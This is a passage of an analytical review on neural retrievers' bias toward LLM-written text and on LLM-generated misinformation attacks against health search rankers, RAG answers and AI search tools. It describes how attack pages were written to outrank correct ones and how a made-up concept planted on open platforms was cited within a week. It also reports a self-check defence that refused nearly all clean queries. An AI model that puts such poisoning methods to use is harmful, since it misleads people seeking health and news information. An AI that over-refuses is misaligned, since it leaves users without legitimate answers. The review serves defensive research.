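To measure source bias, Dai and colleagues score the same ranking twice. The first score counts only human documents as relevant, and the second counts only AI documents. Relative Delta is the difference between the two scores divided by their average:

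Relative Delta = (human nDCG − AI nDCG) / ((human nDCG + AI nDCG) / 2) × 100%

A negative value means that the AI versions rank higher. The scale runs from −200% to 200%.

*Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, 2024) reported source bias on an earlier set of SciFact twins. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reprints the nDCG@1 scores for ANCE: 15.3 for human text and 24.7 for AI text. The human score minus the AI score is −9.4 and their average is 20.0, so Relative Delta is −47.0%.

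Xion and Nejdl's printed formula omits the division by two and would give −9.4 / 40.0, or −23.5%. Their tables list −47.0, so they evidently used the original formula. They also report −117.2 for another model, which the printed formula cannot produce because its minimum is −100.

The underlying counts show a smaller bias than the percentage suggests. With yes-or-no relevance judgments, nDCG@1 is the share of queries with a relevant document in first place. Out of SciFact's 300 queries, ANCE ranked a relevant human abstract first for 46, a relevant AI rewrite first for 74, and neither for 180. AI rewrites therefore made up 62% of the relevant documents ranked first, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

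Relative Delta also depends heavily on the cutoff. For the same ANCE rankings, it goes from −47.0 at nDCG@1 to −17.3 at nDCG@3 and −14.2 at nDCG@5, presumably because a longer list often has room for both versions.

The measured bias also depends on the rewrites. Dai and colleagues used a different prompt to generate new SciFact rewrites for Cocktail, and ANCE's value changed from −47.0 to −29.6. The value for Contriever, a dense retriever tested here in a version trained on MS MARCO, changed from −25.5 to +1.5. The second change removes the bias, though Dai and colleagues call both discrepancies slight. A result from one set of rewrites and 300 queries therefore deserves little weight on its own.

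### The trade-off reported in 2024

The evidence was much stronger across all 16 Cocktail datasets. The ten neural models ranked AI text higher, with an average Relative Delta of −29.7 at nDCG@1 and each model scoring between −25 and −36. The average on NQ-UTD was −39.3, so the rewriting model's prior knowledge is unlikely to be the cause. BM25 ranked human text higher, with an average of +22.0.

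Dai and colleagues also found that the more accurate neural models were more biased, with a correlation of −0.798 between nDCG and Relative Delta. The averages in their results table give a weaker correlation, about −0.66. They concluded that retrieval models trade off ranking quality against source bias. This was the standard view for a time, and it was discouraging because it implied that better search would favour AI text more.

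However, the comparison covered only ten models, and all eight neural retrievers among them were trained on MS MARCO. It therefore could not show whether the bias came from being good at retrieval or from training on that dataset.

### Counting sources instead of relevant documents

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects to measuring source bias with relevance scores. Relevance judgments are incomplete, so these scores conflate who wrote a document with whether anyone labelled it relevant.

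In their example, the top ten has human documents at ranks 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 10 and AI documents at the other four. Only the AI documents at ranks 3 and 4 and the human documents at ranks 6 and 8 are judged relevant. The relevance score favours AI text because its relevant documents rank higher, even though human text holds six of the ten places, including the first two.

They propose three measures that ignore relevance:

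- Source ratio (SR@k) is the share of the top k documents that come from one source.
- Normalised discounted source ratio (NDSR@k) is the same share with each rank weighted by 1 / log₂(rank + 1), as in nDCG.
- Mean average source ratio (MASR) resembles average precision. At each rank where a source has a document, take that source's share of the list so far, then average these shares over the source's documents.

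For each measure, the preference is (human − AI) / (human + AI), which runs from −1 to 1. A Δ before the name, as in ΔNDSR@5, indicates this difference. The example list gives these results:

| Measure | Human | AI | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted gain from relevant documents | 0.67 | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| SR@10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| NDSR@10 | 0.66 | 0.34 | +0.31 |
| MASR | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.27 |

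The objection is fair, but it applies less to Cocktail, where both twins always have the same relevance label. The relevant human documents at ranks 6 and 8 could be the originals of the AI documents at ranks 3 and 4. If so, the model put the AI version first in both relevant pairs, and the relevance score would correctly reflect that. The new measures cover the whole list, including irrelevant documents. For misinformation, the relevant pairs matter more, since a false copy of an irrelevant page does little harm.

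Huang and colleagues also explain why BM25 favours human text. They tested four word-matching formulas on eight datasets. With human queries, the formulas favoured human documents, but when GPT-4 rephrased the queries, the preference shrank and often reversed. On HotpotQA, for example, BM25's ΔMASR went from +0.118 to −0.016. Word matching ranks documents higher when their vocabulary resembles the query's, and human queries use vocabulary similar to that of human documents. A research agent that writes its own queries may therefore lose whatever protection BM25 seemed to offer against AI text.

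### Before and after training on relevance labels

Xion and Nejdl tested whether source bias comes from training. They started with dense retrievers trained on raw or automatically paired text, without human relevance judgments, and measured Relative Delta at nDCG@1 before and after training them on MS MARCO. They tested on the earlier SciFact twins and NQ320K, which has Google users' questions and Wikipedia passages.

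| Model | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Contriever is the clearest case. On SciFact, it went from ranking human text first 83 times and AI text first 68 times to 72 and 93 times, respectively. Either gap alone could be due to chance, but almost the same reversal appears on NQ320K, which has 7,830 test queries.

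The other rows are harder to interpret. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight comparisons favoured AI text, but three of the eight had shifted towards human text, which contradicts Xion and Nejdl's claim that this training consistently shifts rankings towards AI text. The training runs they did themselves also seem to have damaged the models. On SciFact, one AugTriever model's human nDCG@1 fell from 21.7 to 3.0, so its −75.9 is based on only about 9 human and 20 AI first places. The trained Contriever was a public release and did not have this problem.

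Other training data had different effects. After training on human passages from NQ320K, all four models favoured human text on that dataset, with values from +32.6 to +96.4. Contriever's value on NQ320K was +96.4 after training on the human passages but −49.7 after training on their AI rewrites, so a retriever can evidently learn either preference. Training on SciFact gave mixed results.

A larger study by Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, supports the main point. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets, using ΔNDSR@5. The five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance labels favoured AI text on all 14 datasets. The three trained without such labels and the five general-purpose embedding models had mixed preferences. Training the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO shifted their average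 preference towards AI text, from +0.02 to −0.07 for Contriever, from −0.02 to −0.11 for E5 and from +0.17 to −0.09 for SimCSE.

These results also undermine the trade-off from 2024. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, calculated from the scores that Huang and colleagues list for each one:

| Retriever | Training | nDCG@5 | ΔNDSR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | Relevance labels | 0.498 | −0.106 |
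| DRAGON | Relevance labels | 0.594 | −0.099 |
| GTE | General-purpose | 0.600 | −0.072 |
| BGE | General-purpose | 0.601 | −0.013 |
| E5 | General-purpose | 0.588 | +0.007 |
| Contriever | Unsupervised | 0.450 | +0.019 |

DRAGON is far more accurate than ANCE but no more biased, and BGE matches DRAGON's accuracy with almost no average preference. However, opposite preferences on different datasets can produce an average near zero. E5's preference ranged from −0.185 on Touché-2020 to +0.215 on Climate-FEVER.

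### Surface traits that pass for relevance

Training on human relevance judgments can teach a retrieval model to favour AI text. Huang and colleagues found that in MS MARCO, passages relevant to a query differ from irrelevant ones in style as well as content. Relevant passages are more predictable to a language model and use slightly more specific words, probably because editors tended to pick clear, well-written passages. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a model that learns to treat these traits as signs of relevance will give AI text a higher score.

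The mathematics of the training method shows when this happens. With ideal training, the score of a document for a query is, apart from a constant,

log [P(content | relevant) / P(content | irrelevant)] + log [P(style | content, relevant) / P(style | content, irrelevant)]

The probabilities describe the relevant and irrelevant examples for that query. If style has the same distribution in both groups once content is fixed, the second term is zero and style does not affect the score. Otherwise, the best way to tell the groups apart uses style.

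Huang and colleagues tested this by training the same model, BERT, with different irrelevant examples:

| Irrelevant examples | ΔNDSR@5 | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other queries in the same training batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Relevant passages for other queries, chosen by BM25 | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| The first kind plus one difficult passage from the whole corpus | −0.097 | 0.493 |
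| Only difficult passages from the whole corpus | −0.109 | 0.487 |

In the first two rows, the relevant and irrelevant examples are all passages that an editor once found useful, so style is a weak signal of relevance. The bias nearly disappears, and nDCG falls by less than 0.02. BM25 picked difficult examples in the second row too, so the bias depends on where the irrelevant examples come from, and their difficulty alone does not produce it.

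The researchers also found that the average difference between the embeddings of AI and human versions points in a similar direction to the difference between relevant and irrelevant passages. Removing that direction from the document embeddings left 13% to 68% of the original bias, depending on the retriever. Some of the remaining bias may come from traits that one direction cannot capture. Huang and colleagues describe training on relevance labels as a plausible contributor to source bias, but not its only cause.

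Length might explain the preference for AI text, since most Cocktail rewrites are shorter than their originals, by up to 19% on average, and dense retrievers tend to favour short passages. Huang and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, write versions that were 3% to 45% longer than the human text. The five label-trained retrievers still favoured AI text on most datasets, but their average preference shrank from about −0.10 to between −0.03 and −0.07. Length therefore can't explain the direction of the bias, but it may explain a good part of its size. The change of rewriting model could also have contributed to the smaller preference.

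### The perplexity explanation

Dai's first explanation for source bias was that AI text has more focused meaning and less noise, which makes it easier to match. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, then proposed a more specific cause. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words, it is

exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(word | preceding words))

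AI text is usually more predictable than human text, which means it has lower perplexity. Wang and colleagues argue that retrievers learn to score predictable text higher because training a network to predict words and training it to match queries move its embeddings in similar directions. Their proof assumes a simplified network.

Their most direct evidence comes from having Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At lower temperatures, the rewrites had lower perplexity and ANCE gave them higher scores, with correlations below −0.8 on all three datasets. But these correlations appear to be calculated from one average per temperature, and averages can correlate almost perfectly even if perplexity has only a small effect on each document.

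Wang and colleagues also estimated the causal effect of perplexity on retrieval scores with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts perplexity from whether a human or an AI wrote the document, and the second predicts the retrieval score from that predicted perplexity. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker support than it seems, because the method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. With a single yes-or-no predictor, the estimate is the average score gap between AI and human text divided by their average perplexity gap. A score gap caused by length or vocabulary would therefore still be counted as an effect of perplexity.

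Huang and colleagues later found little direct connection between perplexity and retrieval scores. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.033 to −0.021, so perplexity accounts for at most roughly 0.1% of the variation in scores. Perplexity could still play a role in source bias, because most of that variation reflects what the documents are about, and a tiny advantage can decide the order of two versions with the same meaning.

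Xion and Nejdl did compare such pairs. They attached a word-prediction layer to each retriever's network and measured how often the version with lower perplexity got the higher relevance score. Chance would give 50%. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, although its preference had by then switched to AI text. The added layer came from the original BERT and may fit a retrained network poorly, which would make the perplexity estimates noisy. Still, if low perplexity were the main reason for the bias, the trained model's rate should have been well above 50%, so low perplexity is more likely one of several markers of polished text than the cause of the bias.

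### What source bias predicts about false documents

Source bias should give a false AI rewrite a small advantage over the human page it copies when the retriever was trained on MS MARCO. A ΔNDSR@5 of −0.10 means AI text holds 55% of the top five, weighted by rank, instead of 50%. Some of the loss in the RetrieverGuard test may therefore be due to style. That share is probably modest, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to make only minor changes and presumably kept much of the human wording, whereas Llama 2 rewrote whole documents for Cocktail.

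The bias can also make a model look more robust than it is. A retriever that favours human text will rank false AI twins lower, so it will score well on a test that uses only such twins, even though it may have no resistance to falsehoods written by people.

Source bias does not predict how well a retriever distinguishes true claims from false ones. A model with no preference for either source could still rank a false twin above its original half the time. The dense retrievers that Abrishamchian and colleagues tested on small factual edits ranked the original higher only 56% to 58% of the time. Removing source bias would not help them choose between two AI-generated pages that disagree, which will happen more often as more of the web is AI-written. AI text can also fill a results page without source bias, since optimised articles also dominated under BM25 in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

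True twins are just as useful for testing defences. A model trained on false twins could learn to demote AI prose instead of false claims, and it would still pass a test containing only human originals and false AI copies. If the defence lowers the rank of true twins as much as false ones, it is detecting AI authorship and will also demote accurate AI-written pages.

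## Documents written to outrank correct ones: attacks on health search

Someone who wants people to read a false health page will write it for a particular search. GPT-3.5 wrote the false twins in RetrieverGuard without being given any queries, so they are a poor guide to what a deliberate attack can achieve. *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests six targeted attacks on topics from the 2020 and 2021 TREC health tracks, for which assessors had already judged real pages. In the attack it proposes, few-shot adversarial prompting (FSAP), a language model is given a few false pages written by people and writes a new one in the same manner.

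### The attacks and the pools

The attacks differ mainly in what the language model starts from. Two reword an existing false page, and a third, fact inversion, turns the claims of a correct page into their opposites. Free generation, which Bigdeli and colleagues call the Liar attack, starts from only the question and the wrong answer to argue for. FSAP imitates false pages, on the same topic in one version and on unrelated topics in another. The second version is more worrying because it works for questions that nobody has yet written misinformation about.

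The test needs topics with both correct and false pages. Of the 46 topics from 2020, all about COVID-19, only 22 had at least one of each that met the selection criteria, while 27 of the 35 judged topics from 2021 did. For each of these topics, Bigdeli and colleagues took up to ten of the most helpful pages and up to ten of the most harmful. The harmful pages, all human-written, looked credible to the assessors. Each attack produced one new document for every helpful page, or 193 documents for 2020 and 229 for 2021.

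Four models ranked the documents. MonoBERT and MonoT5 are rerankers trained on relevance labels, and the other two rank by similarity between OpenAI embeddings (text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small). Each document received the score of its highest-scoring 512-token passage, so covering other subjects did not lower a long page's score.

### The help-defeat rate

The help-defeat rate of a false document is the share of a topic's helpful pages that it outscores:

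help-defeat rate = helpful pages with a lower score than the false document / all helpful pages for the topic

The mean help-defeat rate is the percentage of helpful documents that an attack document outscores, averaged over all the documents from one attack. Suppose four helpful documents about antibiotics and colds score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and an attack produces two documents that score 0.8 and 0.5. The first outscores three of the four helpful documents (75%) and the second outscores one (25%), so the mean is 50%.

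If false documents and helpful pages had the same spread of scores, a false document would outrank about 50% of the helpful pages on average, so 50% is the baseline for these results. Bigdeli and colleagues define a successful attack as one that outranks every helpful page, but a high mean doesn't show how often that happens. With ten helpful pages, a mean of 90% could come from false documents that always rank just below the best helpful page, or from nine in ten that rank first and one in ten that ranks last.

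These are the results for documents written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Attack | Starting material | Mean help-defeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting or paraphrasing | A false page on the topic | Often below 50% |
| Fact inversion | A correct page on the topic | About 59% to 72% |
| FSAP across topics | Three false pages on other topics | Up to 97.2% |
| Free generation | The question and a wrong answer | Up to 99.2% |

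FSAP within a topic did about as well as free generation. The paraphrases often ranked lower than the human-written false pages they came from, so AI wording alone did not raise a document's rank here.

The successful attacks probably worked because their pages dealt only with the question. The ranking models scored each document against the topic's short query and full question together, and free generation started from that same text. The people who wrote the helpful pages had never seen it. A real attacker would have to guess how people phrase their searches, which is easy for common health questions and harder for unusual ones.

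### Pools without ordinary pages

The pools contained only helpful, harmful and adversarial documents. A real search engine must also rank neutral pages, irrelevant ones and many that nobody has judged.

Adding such pages would not change the help-defeat rate, because all four models score each document separately and other pages don't affect the order of a false document and a helpful one. But it would change what the rate means for a searcher, since a false document could outscore 90% of the helpful pages and still rank 200th if enough neutral pages scored higher. This is not very likely for the 2021 topics because assessors mostly read pages that some system had ranked in its top 20, though those systems were not the four tested here.

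Bigdeli and colleagues also skipped the first stage of retrieval and did not test BM25. Their result is best read as a measure of how a reranker orders the documents it is given.

### Some of the wins were not misinformation

A language model asked for a false document may write a correct or noncommittal one instead. Bigdeli and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check whether each document took the intended false stance. For FSAP across topics, the results were:

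| Writing model | 2020 topics (COVID-19) | 2021 topics (general health) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek, 14.8 billion parameters | 31.1% | 75.1% |

The help-defeat rate can overstate how often misinformation outranks helpful pages, because it also counts wins by documents that don't carry the false stance. The DeepSeek documents for 2020 had a mean help-defeat rate above 94.9% with all four ranking models. But if only 31.1% of those documents carried the false stance, misinformation outranked a helpful page in about 26% to 31% of the comparisons. For GPT-4o on the same topics, the highest help-defeat rate was 96.4%, but misinformation won only 64% to 68% of the comparisons.

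The DeepSeek documents without the false stance also ranked highly. Even if every false document had outscored every helpful page, the others must have outscored about 93% of the helpful pages on average to produce the overall rate. Falsehood therefore can't explain their high ranking. They act as an accidental control, similar to the true twins in Cocktail, although nobody checked whether they were correct or merely vague. A deliberate control would have the same model argue for the right answer under otherwise identical instructions.

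It isn't clear why so few of the 2020 documents were false. The models may have avoided writing misinformation about COVID-19. FSAP across topics also requires the model to infer from unrelated examples what a false answer to the new question would be. The need for this inference can't be the whole explanation, because free generation gives the model the wrong answer, and only 35.2% of the 2020 documents DeepSeek wrote that way supported it.

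Another experiment suggests that including unchecked documents can make a measured effect much smaller. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two language models judged whether generated passages supported the intended wrong answer. On two-choice questions, passages that failed this check had effects three to seven times smaller than those that passed. On a set of more open questions, the difference was only 1.1 to 2.4 times. The two judges were also among the three models that answered the questions. This may exaggerate the difference, because a passage that a model judges to support a wrong answer is also likely to mislead that model.

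### One model as writer and judge

GPT-4o wrote most of the adversarial documents and judged both their stance and whether they looked adversarial. Its judgements may be biased, because language models tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight newer models answered 620 questions from doctors and ranked all eight answers to each, with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight models showed this bias.

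Identifying a document's stance leaves less room for taste than ranking answers by quality. GPT-4o also showed little sign of leniency toward its own documents. On the 2020 topics, it flagged more than half of its own free-generation documents as adversarial. It flagged 17.1% of its own documents from FSAP across topics, compared with 2.1% of DeepSeek's.

That last comparison is hard to interpret because fewer of DeepSeek's documents were false, and a correct document should pass. The same problem affects the claim that FSAP is harder to detect than free generation. In 2020, 82.9% of GPT-4o's documents from FSAP across topics passed, but about a third of all its documents from that method did not carry the false stance. If all of those passed, about 75% of the false ones did. That is still well above the pass rate for free generation, so the claim still holds, but by a smaller margin.

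If GPT-4o misunderstood the evidence on a treatment, it could write a muddled document and then misread the document's stance in the same way. This would be a more serious problem than leniency. People could estimate how often it happens by reading a sample of the documents.

### What the documents did to answers

Amirshahi and colleagues gave the same documents to language models that answer health questions. They used a different model family, Google's Gemini, to judge the answers, and a second judge from OpenAI mostly agreed with it (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.90 for 2020 and 0.82 for 2021). This table shows how often GPT-4.1 answered correctly when it got one page and a neutrally worded question:

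| Page given to GPT-4.1 | 2020 topics | 2021 topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Helpful, human | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| False, human | 70.3% | 37.7% |
| Rewritten false page | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| Paraphrased false page | 83.4% | 62.9% |
| Fact inversion | 78.8% | 34.5% |
| FSAP across topics | 59.6% | 20.5% |
| FSAP within a topic | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Free generation | 19.2% | 4.4% |

The attacks that ranked highest also misled the model most, so a system that retrieves documents before answering is more likely to retrieve the ones that mislead it most. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, did no better than GPT-4.1 against free generation on the 2021 topics, with 2.6% correct, though newer models may still resist the attacks better in general.

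Stance probably explains some of the differences between attacks. On the 2021 topics, FSAP within a topic produced the false stance in 98.7% of documents, 13.5 points more often than FSAP across topics, and accuracy was 14.4 points lower. The two versions may therefore be about equally persuasive when they produce a falsehood. The rewritten pages misled GPT-4.1 less than the human originals did, perhaps because GPT-4o toned down or corrected some claims as it rewrote them.

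Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that models resist COVID-19 misinformation better than other health misinformation, and suggest that developers trained them more carefully on that subject. But the 2020 test was also easier, because fewer of its FSAP documents were false. Some of the difference still seems real, because the human-written false pages, which assessors had checked, also did much less damage in 2020.

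### How the wording of the question changed accuracy

Each question had a neutral wording, one that implied the treatment works, and one that implied it does not. In the positive wording, the user might say that a doctor recommended the treatment and ask how it works. In the doubtful wording, the user might express doubt and ask for confirmation. If the treatment does not work, the positive wording contradicts the evidence and the doubtful wording agrees with it. If the treatment does work, the reverse is true.

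With no documents, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 25 of the 27 questions from 2021 when the question's wording agreed with the evidence, 24 when it was neutral and 18 when it contradicted the evidence. One helpful page nearly removed this effect, with accuracy of at least 93.0% for every wording. With a false page written by a human, accuracy was 50.9% when the wording agreed with the evidence, 37.7% when it was neutral and 32.6% when it contradicted the evidence. With free-generation documents, accuracy was at most 4.4%, so wording hardly mattered.

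Amirshahi and colleagues report that this order was the same for all models and datasets. It generally holds in their tables, but there are exceptions. For example, with a helpful page on a 2020 topic, GPT-5 was correct 86.0% of the time when the wording agreed with the evidence and 95.8% when the wording contradicted it.

### When a reranker chose the evidence

Researchers picked the documents in most of these experiments. In one, MonoT5 chose the ten passages it ranked highest from all the helpful, harmful and adversarial documents for a topic. With the 2020 data, about 92% of those passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 24.9% of neutral questions correctly when given them. With the 2021 data, the figures were about 94% and 13.0%.

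These shares look less extreme given the makeup of the pool, which held the output of all six attacks. There were six adversarial documents for every helpful page, and adversarial documents made up about 78% of the total. Per document, they took about three times as many places as the helpful pages did. The preference for adversarial passages may be stronger than that, because real web pages are often long and would have contributed more passages each. Even so, much of the collapse in accuracy is due to the number of adversarial documents in the pool.

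The accuracy figures also rest on few questions. The percentages reported for the ten-passage tests are all close to multiples of 1/16 for 2020 and 1/23 for 2021, so these tests seem to have left out some topics. If so, the 13.0% is three correct answers out of 23. Accuracy on the 2021 topics was 17.3% when the wording agreed with the evidence and 4.3% when it contradicted it, which would be a difference of three questions.

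### Counter-GEO-Bench and the honest optimiser

A defence that removes everything optimised for search would harm honest publishers. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this harm. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI search systems use them in their answers.

The dataset started with 1,000 queries, each with five pages from Google's top results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote two new versions of one of the five pages. The benign version had clearer structure and a more authoritative tone but kept all the facts. The false version used similar techniques and added a specific false claim. An automatic filter discarded unnatural or unsuitable rewrites, leaving 250 queries where both versions passed, and a manual check removed three more. Each of the remaining 247 queries has a clean condition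 with the original page, a benign condition and a false condition. The other four pages are the same in all three.

The benchmark mainly tests what happens after retrieval, since a page that competes with only four others has a good chance of reaching the answering model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each attack 1 if the answer asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 otherwise. On a sample of 150 answers, its scores matched one person's 124 times and another's 137 times, while the two people agreed with each other 123 times. Claude Opus 4.6 and the page writer come from the same company, but self-preference is less of a concern because the answers came from three other models.

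Three of the defences remove suspicious passages before the model answers. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are general safety filters from IBM and Meta. C-GEO Guard is a small detector that Zheng and colleagues trained on rewrites from the same process, which probably flatters its result. The false-positive rate is the share of passages that a filter wrongly removes, reported separately for the clean and benign conditions:

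| Defence | Attack success | Removed, clean condition | Removed, benign condition | Removed, false condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | – | – | – |
| Granite Guardian | 54.0% | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.5% | 0.65% | 0.47% | 0.83% |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | 2.30% | 2.16% | 10.27% |

The last column probably understates how many false passages C-GEO Guard caught, because the passages counted in each condition (about 2,780, or 11 per query) seem to include those from the four unchanged pages.

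A fourth defence, NVIDIA's NeMo Self-Check, has the answering model check its own draft against the retrieved text and refuse if the draft lacks support. With Meta's Llama 4 Scout, it cut attack success to 0.4%, by far the lowest figure in the study, but it also refused 98.4% of the clean queries. Measuring only attack success would make a system that answers almost nothing look the safest, so the false-positive rate is needed too. For a defence that blocks whole answers, this rate is the share of clean or benign queries refused.

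The benign rewrites test whether C-GEO Guard merely recognises optimised text. If it did, it would remove benign rewrites and leave clean pages alone. It removed both at nearly the same rate, so it must be responding to something specific to the false versions. That might not be the false claim, because the false versions also contain invented experts, studies and statistics. The automatic filter even favoured false versions that differed more from the original than the benign ones did. An honest page with many real citations, or a false page with none, would be a harder test.

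With Granite Guardian as the filter, attack success on Llama 4 rose slightly, from 54.7% to 56.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the filter removed accurate passages that contradicted the false claim. But it removed only 0.61% of 2,780 passages, or about 17, while scores changed for 131 of the 247 queries (74 got worse and 57 got better). Most of these changes must have another cause, such as variation between runs, so differences of a few points in attack success deserve little weight.

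Where falsehoods are rare, C-GEO Guard could remove more accurate passages than false ones. On separate data that Zheng and colleagues used to set its threshold, the filter caught 64.6% of false passages and wrongly removed 2.6% of clean ones. At those rates, if one passage in 100 were false, about four in five of the passages it removed would be accurate. Removing accurate passages had little effect in the benchmark, where average accuracy on clean and benign pages changed by only 0.2 points, probably because other passages contained the same information. It could matter more when only one page answers a question.

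## Tests on live search engines and chatbots

The tests described so far used fixed collections of documents. Commercial search engines and chatbots draw on indexes that outsiders cannot inspect, and the companies may filter or reorder results before showing them. Two tests from 2026 put questions to these products as a user would and recorded the responses. One asked about false stories already in circulation, while the other used false pages that the researchers had published themselves.

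### Thirty questions based on propaganda

NPR, the US public radio network, ran the first test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines and got 180 chatbot answers, 120 first pages of search results and 62 AI summaries, which some search engines display above the links.

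One question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Russia had shelled the Kyiv monastery, and pro-Kremlin accounts had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots pointed out the false premise. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends leading questions in its own audits, arguing that many people come to a chatbot with an assumption they want confirmed.

A chatbot answer failed if it did not challenge the false story, and 12 of 180 answers (7%) failed. A results page failed if its relevant links offered only false information, and 18 of 120 pages (15%) failed. The criterion for results pages is lenient, because a page with five false links above one correction would pass.

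The 7% figure also uses a narrow definition of failure. Chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, so nearly a fifth of their answers neither debunked the story nor counted as a failure. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, a regular audit, has a separate category for answers that decline to judge a claim. Lin and Blachez (2026) counted such answers as failures in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, which reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. By that standard, the chatbots in the NPR test would have failed about 25% of the time, so the two results are similar.

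All these rates come from the same 30 questions. The four search engines' 18 failures could come from as few as five stories if the engines failed on the same ones. The chatbots' lead is plausible, but a different set of 30 stories could change its size considerably.

### Why chatbots did better and summaries did worse

A results page can correct a false premise only if the search engine has indexed a correction and ranked it on the first page. A chatbot can reject the premise in its own words, using facts from its training or a correction published in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that he often starts with chatbots on unfamiliar subjects, partly because they can use sources in other languages. The chatbots may therefore have done better even if their retrieval was no better than the search engines'.

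The AI summaries failed at a higher rate than the links below them, but the rate differed widely between companies. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing seems to account for much of the poor overall result. Summaries may also fail more often because they condense the results into one account, which can leave out a correction that would have been enough for the page of links to pass. This is a guess, since the test did not examine how the summaries were made.

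Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failures" still gave useful context and links. The objection about rarity is fair if the aim is to estimate how often an average user sees propaganda, but it matters less for someone who has just heard one of these stories and looks it up.

Fact-checks seem to help models reject false narratives. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of the false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. But fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which also get more ordinary news coverage, so the fact-checks may explain only part of the difference.

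### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

The trade site Search Engine Journal covered the second test in October 2026. Its article, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), reports that four English-web tools cited a made-up concept within a week, while other topics mostly went uncited. The paper, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), also covers six Chinese tools, four of which cited the concept.

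The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, first needed to know where to publish. They asked the ten tools 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. Many of these sites let almost anyone post. Of the 22 publishing platforms they tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

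They then posted 27 articles, one on each of three topics at nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. The made-up concept was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7%. The articles credited this figure to a white paper from an institute that does not exist. Before publishing, the team checked that none of the ten tools gave any substantive information about the concept. The invented names and numbers served as markers, so an answer containing "94.7%" had almost certainly drawn on a planted article.

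For a week, the team asked each tool five questions a day about each topic. These are the results for the made-up concept, counted from the day each tool first cited a planted article:

| Tool | Answers counted | Cited a planted article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Doubao | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| Wenxin | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Kimi | 20 | 13 | 10 |
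| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | – | 0 | – |

Of the counted answers, 63% cited a planted article. The count excludes the two tools that never cited one and, for the other eight, the days before their first citation. Across all ten tools and the whole week, the rate was a little under 40%.

Perplexity cited the planted articles 13 times but never reproduced a marker, so a citation alone doesn't show that a tool repeated an article's claims. Reproducing a marker doesn't prove that the tool endorsed the claim either, because an answer that quoted the 94.7% figure to question it would also count.

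### The topics that spread less

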